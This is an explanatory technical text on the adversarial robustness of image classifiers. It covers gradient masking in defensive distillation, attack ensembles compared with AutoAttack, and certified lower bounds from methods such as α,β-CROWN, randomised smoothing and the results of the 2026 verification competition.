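During training, the second network learns to produce larger scores to compensate for the division by 100. Without the division, these scores are about 100 times too large for the softmax. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of each image's scores and found an average of 482 on the distilled network, compared with 5.8 on an ordinary one.

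The two-class linear example shows how this affects a search. The score starts at −5, which gives the target class a probability of 0.007. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 100 doesn't move the boundary, so the minimal perturbation still has length 1, but the target's probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero and computes its slope as zero too.

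In exact arithmetic, the logistic loss would still fall at a rate of 500 per unit of length. A program that computes the probability before taking its logarithm loses this information, so L-BFGS stops where it started, whatever the value of c. An untargeted search that tries to raise the loss for the current class has a worse problem, because the slope of that loss is almost zero even in exact arithmetic.

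Carlini and Wagner confirmed this diagnosis by giving the old L-BFGS attack a loss based on the raw scores, which made it work again. They note that dividing the scores by T before the softmax also restores the slopes. The division did not make the single-step fast gradient method work, and they could not explain why.

The defence's original tests on MNIST fit this explanation. The attack success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, so the network appeared more robust as its scores grew.

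Carlini and Wagner's own attack succeeded on every image, but distillation increased the distances it found. With a random target class, the average l2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe the benefit as marginal. All four figures are upper bounds, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from a more distant boundary and how much from a harder search.

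### Checking for a failed attack

Carlini and Wagner propose two tests for any new defence. The first is to try a strong attack that aims for small perturbations, such as theirs. The second is to generate images that an ordinary, undefended network misclassifies with high confidence, then try them on the defended one, because adversarial images for one network often fool another. This needs no gradients from the defended network, so gradient masking cannot block it. Images made this way fooled the distilled networks.

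Some warning signs that an attack is failing follow from logic alone. A larger radius contains every perturbation that a smaller one does, so an attack's success rate should never fall as the radius grows. With no limit on size, an attack should always succeed, because it could replace the image with one from another class. If adding random noise produces adversarial images that a gradient search misses, the gradient search has failed.

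Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, give an example of the same logic. Attacks in ℓ1 tend to make large changes to a few pixels. To test how much the attacks depend on this, they kept the limit on the total change but also capped the change to each colour value of each pixel. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect search could never do better with the cap than without it.

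In practice, APGD, an attack that searches for an adversarial image within a fixed radius, succeeded more often when the change to each colour value was capped. It was tested on ViT-B/16, a transformer-based ImageNet classifier, with an l1 radius of 20. APGD found adversarial examples for 63.5% of 800 images without the cap, and for 78.75% when each colour value could change by at most 32/255. The uncapped search therefore missed adversarial examples that existed for at least 122 images. Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to the limited search, since the cap changes the region that the optimiser has to explore.

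Repeating the uncapped attack narrowed its gap with the capped attack but did not close it. On 700 images with ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, five runs of the uncapped attack raised its success rate from 88.7% to 92.4%. A single run with a cap of 64/255 reached 92.7%, and five capped runs reached 94.4%.

A check like this can expose a failed search without an exact solver or a second network. If the capped search does no better, the original search may still have failed, because both may have missed the same images.

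### Pools of attacks

Different attacks fail on different images, so evaluators run several and keep the best result for each image. They usually use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that searches for an adversarial image within one chosen radius. The four are FAB, two versions of APGD, and a random search called Square.

Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) combined minimum-norm attacks instead, so that one evaluation covers every radius. Their pool contains seven basic methods, including DDN, FMN, the augmented Lagrangian attack ALMA and a minimum-norm version of APGD. They added runs from random starting points and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. For each image, the shortest perturbation found by any attack in the pool is a point on what they call the attack frontier.

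They score an attack by how close it comes to this frontier, using a measure from an earlier benchmark, AttackBench. Suppose a network labels two images correctly, and the best distances in the pool are 1 and 2. Robust accuracy reaches zero at a radius of 2, and the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius is 1.5, the average distance. An attack that finds distances of 1.2 and 2 has an area of 1.6. Its score is

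(2 − 1.6) / (2 − 1.5) = 0.8.

An attack can score 99% without its perturbations being within 1% of the best ones, because the score's denominator depends on the most robust image in the test. If the best distance for that image is ten times the average, an attack can overshoot by 9% on average and still score 99%.

The whole pool is too slow for everyday use, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller ensembles. They counted each forward or backward pass through the network as one query and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack raised the average score most per query. They chose the ensembles on 17 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 13 others. The table shows the number of those 13 networks on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

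| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | AutoAttack's usual radius, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| l2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| l-infinity | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The comparison over the whole curve favours the ensembles, which the researchers tuned for it. AutoAttack works at one radius at a time, so they ran it at ten radii and drew straight lines between the results. At its usual l-infinity radius, AutoAttack was better by 0.2 percentage points on average.

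The l2 results give the clearest sign that a standard evaluation can overestimate robustness. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of 1,000 images apparently robust at a radius of 3, while the 12,000-query ensemble left 15.5%. At least 48 of the images that AutoAttack failed to break therefore had an adversarial example within that radius. The network had been trained against l-infinity perturbations, and an evaluation in that norm alone would not have shown this gap.

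The ensembles miss adversarial examples too. On another ImageNet network, at an l-infinity radius of 4/255, the 12,000-query ensemble found no adversarial example for 33.1% of images, compared with 32.2% for AutoAttack. AutoAttack succeeded on at least nine images where the ensemble failed.

### Why agreement is not proof

Even a perfect score shows only that an ensemble has matched the best results in its own pool, and a new attack could still lower the frontier. Attacks that work in similar ways are likely to share errors. Every attack in this pool uses gradients, so a network that masks its gradients could defeat all of them at once, and they might then agree closely on distances that are much too large. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool does not faithfully evaluate such defences, and suggest adding attacks that do not use gradients.

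Upper bounds alone also cannot prove that one network is more robust than another. When an established defence has already gone through the 12,000-query test, Scionis and colleagues suggest saving time by running only the 4,000-query test on a new candidate and rejecting it if its curve lies entirely below the established one. More queries could only lower the candidate's curve. But the established defence's curve is also made of upper bounds, and a stronger attack might lower it below the candidate's. To prove that the established defence is more robust, we would need a lower bound on its distances.

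### Global search without slopes

Optimisers that don't need slopes are one possible way to avoid both masking and local minima. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) tested seven of them, using only the network's output probabilities. The seven included genetic algorithms and differential evolution, which keep a population of candidate perturbations and combine the better ones.

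The paper first argues that the problem has many local optima, because a simple local search found different perturbations with different random seeds. The search raises randomly chosen pixels until the label changes, then lowers each altered pixel as far as possible. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the search would also give different answers on a linear classifier. In the two-class example, one run could end at (1, 0.5) and another at (0.4, 0.95), since lowering either pixel alone would change the label back in both cases. Yet the l2 problem has only one minimum, at (0.6, 0.8). The paper's conclusion is probably still right for deep networks, where exact solvers have shown descent stopping at local minima.

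The global optimisers did not find perturbations as small as those that gradient attacks find. With a limit of 0.01 on the change to each colour value, none of them fooled the ImageNet network, a ResNet-18, on any image. Carlini and Wagner's attack had succeeded on every image tested on Inception v3, with an average l-infinity size of 0.004. The networks differ, but the optimisers' failure at 0.01 is weak evidence that no adversarial image exists within that limit.

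These methods are called "global" because they search widely, but they are not guaranteed to find a global minimum. Each run could test about 250,000 perturbations, while the ImageNet inputs had 150,528 colour values to adjust. The methods might also fail against defensive distillation. When the probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1, they stay the same until the label changes, so an optimiser that uses only those probabilities cannot measure its progress.

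With a limit of 0.1, a genetic algorithm fooled the ImageNet network on 90% of images, with an average root mean square change of 0.056 per colour value. That is more than eight times the 2013 average for AlexNet.

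## Full-size image networks: lower bounds from certificates

An attack bounds the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation from above, and a certificate bounds it from below. If an attack finds a perturbation of length 0.6 and a certificate covers a radius of 0.4, the minimum lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the attack's perturbation is at most 50% longer than the minimum. A certified radius of 0.01 would be just as valid, but the attack's perturbation could be up to 60 times as long as the minimum.

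As in the one-input examples, the network's score is positive as long as the network keeps the original label. Most certificates replace this score with a simpler function that never lies above it. If the simpler function stays positive throughout a ball around the image, so does the score, and no perturbation in the ball changes the label. Local minima in the score cannot make such a certificate wrong. However, the simpler function may reach zero much closer to the image than the score does, and the certified radius is then much smaller than the smallest adversarial perturbation.

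### Bounds from the steepest slope

In the wider one-input ReLU network, the score is 1 with no perturbation, and the label changes when the score reaches zero. The slope of the score is 4 to the left of −0.2, −1 between −0.2 and 1.2, 4 between 1.2 and 1.5, and −20 beyond that. The minimal perturbation is −0.5, but descent from 0 returns 1.

Since the score never changes by more than 20 per unit of distance, it cannot fall from 1 to 0 within a distance of 0.05. This certified radius is ten times too small because the steep part of the score is far from the starting point. Within a distance of 0.5, the steepest slope is 4, which certifies a radius of 0.25. Together with the upper bound from the attack, this places the minimum between 0.25 and 1.

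We can't use the slope at the starting point here, though the tangent certificate for convex networks does. That slope is −1, which would wrongly certify a radius of 1, twice the true distance.

The radius of 0.25 is still too short because the calculation assumes that the score falls at the steepest rate from the start, whereas on the left it first rises to 1.2. Splitting the range at −0.2 makes the score linear on each side of the split, up to 1.2. On the right, the score reaches zero at 1. On the left, it falls from 1.2 by 4 per unit and reaches zero 0.3 farther on, at −0.5, so the certified radius is exactly 0.5.

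A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which it can change. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, note that computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, but that an overestimate still gives a valid certificate. The simplest overestimate takes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance and multiplies these factors across layers. A ReLU unit never stretches distances, so the product depends only on the weights.

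This product is usually much too large for a deep network, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. If each of ten layers contributes a factor 1.5 times too large, the product is about 58 times too large, and the certified radius is about 1/58 of what the true Lipschitz constant would allow.

### A triangle for each undecided unit

A tighter method bounds each ReLU unit separately. Suppose a unit has input z and output y = max(0, z), and z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of y has a corner at z = 0, so it is not a convex set. The smallest convex set that contains it is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its sides give three inequalities:

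- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The same triangle appears when the on/off variable a in a mixed-integer program can take any value from 0 to 1. The two upper limits on y are u·a and z − l(1 − a). The first increases with a and the second decreases, so y reaches its maximum where they are equal. Solving for a and substituting gives the third inequality.

In the wider one-input network, only the unit with input −r − 0.2 can switch within a radius R between 0.2 and 1.2. Its input lies between −R − 0.2 and R − 0.2, so the triangle's upper side is

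y ≤ (R − 0.2)(R − r)/(2R).

The score is 1 − r − 5y. Replacing y with this upper limit gives a linear function of r, which equals 2 − 4R at r = −R and 1 − R at r = R. Both values are positive for every R below 0.5, so the triangle certifies the exact distance without splitting.

Interval bound propagation, a cruder method, tracks only the range of each unit's output. Here y is between 0 and R − 0.2, so the lower bound on the score is 1 − R − 5(R − 0.2), or 2 − 6R. This bound uses r = R for the first term and r = −R for the second, although r cannot be both.

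| Method | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Sum of all the weights' sizes (35) as the slope | 0.03 |
| Steepest slope anywhere (20) | 0.05 |
| Steepest slope within 0.5 (4) | 0.25 |
| Interval bounds | 0.33 |
| Triangle | 0.5 |
| True distance | 0.5 |

The triangle is no longer exact when several undecided units interact. Take two pixel changes, u and v, and the score

1 − ReLU(u + v) − ReLU(u − v).

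With changes of up to R in each pixel, the two outputs add up to at most 2R, so the true l-infinity distance is 0.5. Each unit's input ranges from −2R to 2R, and the upper side of its triangle is (input + 2R)/2. The two upper limits add up to u + 2R, which can reach 3R, so the triangles certify a radius of only 1/3. At u = R and v = 0, for example, they allow each unit an output of 1.5R, but the true output is R.

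These errors accumulate in a deep network. Loose limits on one layer widen the input ranges for the next, which makes its triangles larger.

### Branch and bound on top of the triangles

Fixing a unit as on or off removes its triangle. In the two-pixel example, suppose we split on the first unit:

1. If it is off, its output is 0. The other unit's upper limit is at most 2R, so this branch is safe for every R below 0.5.
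2. If it is on, its output is u + v. The total can still appear to reach 3R, so this branch needs another split.
3. With the second unit on as well, the total is 2u, which is at most 2R.
4. With the second unit off, the total is u + v, which is also at most 2R.

Two splits therefore raise the certified radius from 1/3 to the exact 0.5.

The program α,β-CROWN combines this search with a fast way of computing bounds. It won the 2026 round of an annual competition for neural network verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In each branch, it works backwards from the score and replaces each undecided unit with a straight line, instead of solving a linear program. If a higher output from the unit would lower the score, the line is the triangle's upper side. Otherwise it is a line below the triangle, y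 = αz, with α between 0 and 1. The result is a linear function of the pixels, and the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers gives its minimum over a ball.

The best α differs from unit to unit, so the program adjusts all of them by gradient ascent to raise the bound. For each split, it adds the condition that the unit is on or off to the objective, with a multiplier β, as in the Lagrange method behind the 2013 procedure. It adjusts β too.

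Any α between 0 and 1 and any β ≥ 0 give a valid lower bound, so stopping the ascent early only makes the certificate smaller than it could be. Stopping an attack early still gives a valid upper bound. Both errors widen the gap between the bounds, but the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation still lies between them.

The bound depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. Adding ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) to a score doesn't change it, but using separate triangles for the two copies allows the difference to be non-zero. *ReluSplitter*, one of the competition's benchmarks, similarly rewrites a network so that more of its units are undecided, which makes proofs harder without changing the outputs or the smallest perturbation. α,β-CROWN still decided all 120 of its cases.

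### Growing a ball piece by piece

Branch and bound usually checks one radius at a time and starts over for each new radius. The GeoCert algorithm, by Jordan and colleagues, instead grows a single ball around the image until it touches the decision boundary.

The linear pieces of a ReLU network fit together face to face, and crossing a face normally switches one unit. GeoCert keeps a list of faces, ordered by distance from the image:

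1. List the faces of the piece that contains the image, including any part of the decision boundary inside it.
2. Take the closest face off the list.
3. If it is part of the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the minimal perturbation.
4. If not, add the faces of the piece on its other side, and return to step 2.

In the one-input network, the first piece runs from −0.2 to 1.2 and contains a boundary point at 1. The closest face is at −0.2, a distance of 0.2. The piece behind it has a boundary point at −0.5. That point is now the closest item on the list, so the algorithm stops with the exact answer, without opening the pieces beyond 1.2.

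The distance to the closest face on the list is always a lower bound, because the algorithm has already searched everything nearer. The algorithm by Jordan and colleagues therefore still gives a certificate if time runs out. The piece search by Croce and colleagues gives only an upper bound.

Computing each distance requires solving a convex program, and a piece may have as many faces as the network has units. If an attack has already found an adversarial perturbation of length U, GeoCert can ignore everything beyond U and skip the faces of the many units that cannot switch within that distance. But GeoCert must still examine every piece that the final ball reaches, and in a large network there may be far too many.

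### Searches with a provable error

*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) proposes two lightweight strategies for approximating the minimal l2 distance and gives a theory that bounds their error in advance. In the paper's experiments, the approximation worked for inputs close to the decision boundary.

A short calculation shows why being close helps. Suppose the score at the image is g, its slope has length G, and the slope changes by at most K per unit of distance. After a step of length t in any direction, the score is at least

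g − Gt − Kt²/2.

After a step of length t directly down the slope, it is at most

g − Gt + Kt²/2.

The distance at which the first expression reaches zero is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation. If the second expression reaches zero, the distance at which it does so is an upper bound. As g shrinks, the K terms matter less and both bounds approach g/G.

For the ellipse with score 1 − u²/9 − v², K is 2. From (2, 0), the lower bound is 0.56 and the true distance is 0.71. The second expression never reaches zero there, so a step down the slope has no guarantee in advance, and DeepFool's perturbation was 77% too long. From (2.9, 0), which is much closer to the edge, the lower and upper bounds are 0.089 and 0.127, and the true distance is 0.1.

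This calculation requires a smooth score. In a ReLU network, the slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite K exists across a switch.

A grid search can also have a bounded error. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) estimates the minimal distance by testing only points on a grid. The estimate is at most half a grid step too large if the score at each grid point is high enough relative to the Lipschitz constants to rule out a label change in the surrounding cell.

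A grid for the one-input network could have points 0.2 apart. The slope near the start is never steeper than 4, so a point with score s keeps its label for a distance of at least s/4. At −0.4 the score is 0.4, so the label stays the same for at least 0.1 on each side, which is half the grid spacing. For grid points closer to the start, the label stays the same over at least that distance. The first misclassified grid point is −0.6, so the minimal perturbation is between 0.5 and 0.6. This method is difficult to use on images because the grid has too many points. Even with three brightness levels per pixel, the grid for an MNIST image has about 10³⁷⁴.

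### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. This procedure defines a new classifier, and the certificate applies to that classifier. Computing the certificate doesn't require analysing the network's units.

Suppose the network gives the same label to a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Then no l2 perturbation shorter than

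σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all networks that give the label to a share p of the noisy copies, the most fragile is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at the distance the formula gives. Moving the image to that boundary cuts the share to one half. For any other network with the same p, the share falls no faster.

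We can only estimate p from samples, so the certificate is valid with a stated probability. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is above 99.3%, which certifies a radius of about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius we can certify rises to only 3.8σ. Increasing σ raises these limits, but the added noise also makes the images harder to classify.

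The smoothed classifier can have a large certified radius even when the original network's minimal perturbation is small. For example, suppose a one-input network gives the wrong label only between 0.10 and 0.11. Its minimal perturbation from 0 is 0.1. With σ = 0.5, fewer than 1% of noisy copies fall in that band, and the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 1.2. We therefore can't use this radius as a lower bound to pair with an attack on the original network.

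The formula also gives weak l-infinity bounds for large images. For an ImageNet input with 150,528 colour values, an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.0026, about two-thirds of one brightness level.

### What verifiers could decide in 2026

The 2026 competition tested 13 verifiers on networks for aircraft control, power systems, image recognition and other tasks. In the main track, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. Many of these networks were small, and the image networks were harder to verify. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five image benchmarks. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

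| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Cases | Proven | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, one ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks trained for certification | not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
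| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

For the ResNets and the transformers, the benchmark's designers removed images that a simple bound could already certify, so these shares do not describe typical images. The transformers had more undecided cases than the ResNets despite being far smaller, probably because the multiplications and softmax in their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLU units.

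VGG16 is the only full-size ImageNet classifier in the table. Its 18 cases allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and their time limits add up to six hours. The cases show that a verifier can prove something about a network this large, but they are too few and too varied to estimate the network's robust accuracy.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs PGD to look for an adversarial image, then tries to prove robustness with linear bounds but no splitting. It found 33 adversarial images on CIFAR-100 and 11 on the networks trained for certification, as many as the best verifier, α,β-CROWN, found on each benchmark. SuperSimple proved no cases robust on either, so α,β-CROWN's advantage came entirely from its proofs. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out the images that are easy to prove robust.

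### Certified accuracy and what remains undecided

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust at a given radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for six convolutional networks trained with a loss that includes interval bounds. For each network, α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images for up to 1,000 seconds each.

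The last column of the table gives an upper limit by counting the undecided images along with the certified ones. This assumes that the verifier decided every case that did not time out.

| Dataset and l-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
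| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% to 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8% to 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4% to 32.4% |

At a radius of 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's. But their ranges overlap, so the wide network could be more robust but harder to verify. The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs. Certified accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which network has the longer minimal perturbations.

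Narrow ranges take a lot of computing, with the 2,994 timeouts alone, at 1,000 seconds each, adding up to almost 35 days. Narrow ranges also depend on training the network to be easy to verify, which makes it less accurate. The networks trained for a radius of 8/255 mislabel more than 40% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. In the worst case, such training is harder than attacking. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding weights that make a ReLU network robust on even one image belongs to a class of problems that most researchers believe is strictly harder than NP.

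Certified accuracy is measured on a test set and gives no guarantee for new images. One remedy is to check each image as it arrives, as Marro and Lombardi's proposed defence does. A check that uses an attack can err only by accepting a vulnerable image, while one that uses a certificate can err only by rejecting a robust image.

In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) seek a guarantee for all inputs at once. They define confidence as the difference between the highest score and the next highest, and look for the lowest confidence above which a given perturbation cannot change any label. Their solver computes upper and lower bounds on this threshold and gradually tightens them. On small image networks, the average gap between the bounds after three hours was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an earlier verifier.

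### Mistakes in the proofs

Accepting a certificate usually means trusting the verifier, and verifiers contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but its organisers often don't know the right answer in advance.

On the vision transformers, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The benchmark excludes nearly all images with known adversarial examples, so it is unlikely to expose a false proof. On other benchmarks, ten of ACT's results were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Its score on the transformers is therefore weak evidence that all 200 images are robust.

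Two benchmarks test directly for false proofs. One turns 100 logical formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, similar to the network used to show that finding attacks is NP-hard. The other, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. SuperSimple's PGD search found none of the hidden counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and received one penalty.

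Rounding also causes errors close to the decision boundary. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point, so a perturbation that leaves the label unchanged in exact arithmetic may change it on a computer. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one verifier could prove a case, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rules require the perturbed input to satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment. They accept output errors of up to 0.0001 but do not treat them as disproof of another verifier's claim. They describe proofs that a separate program can check as a long-term goal.
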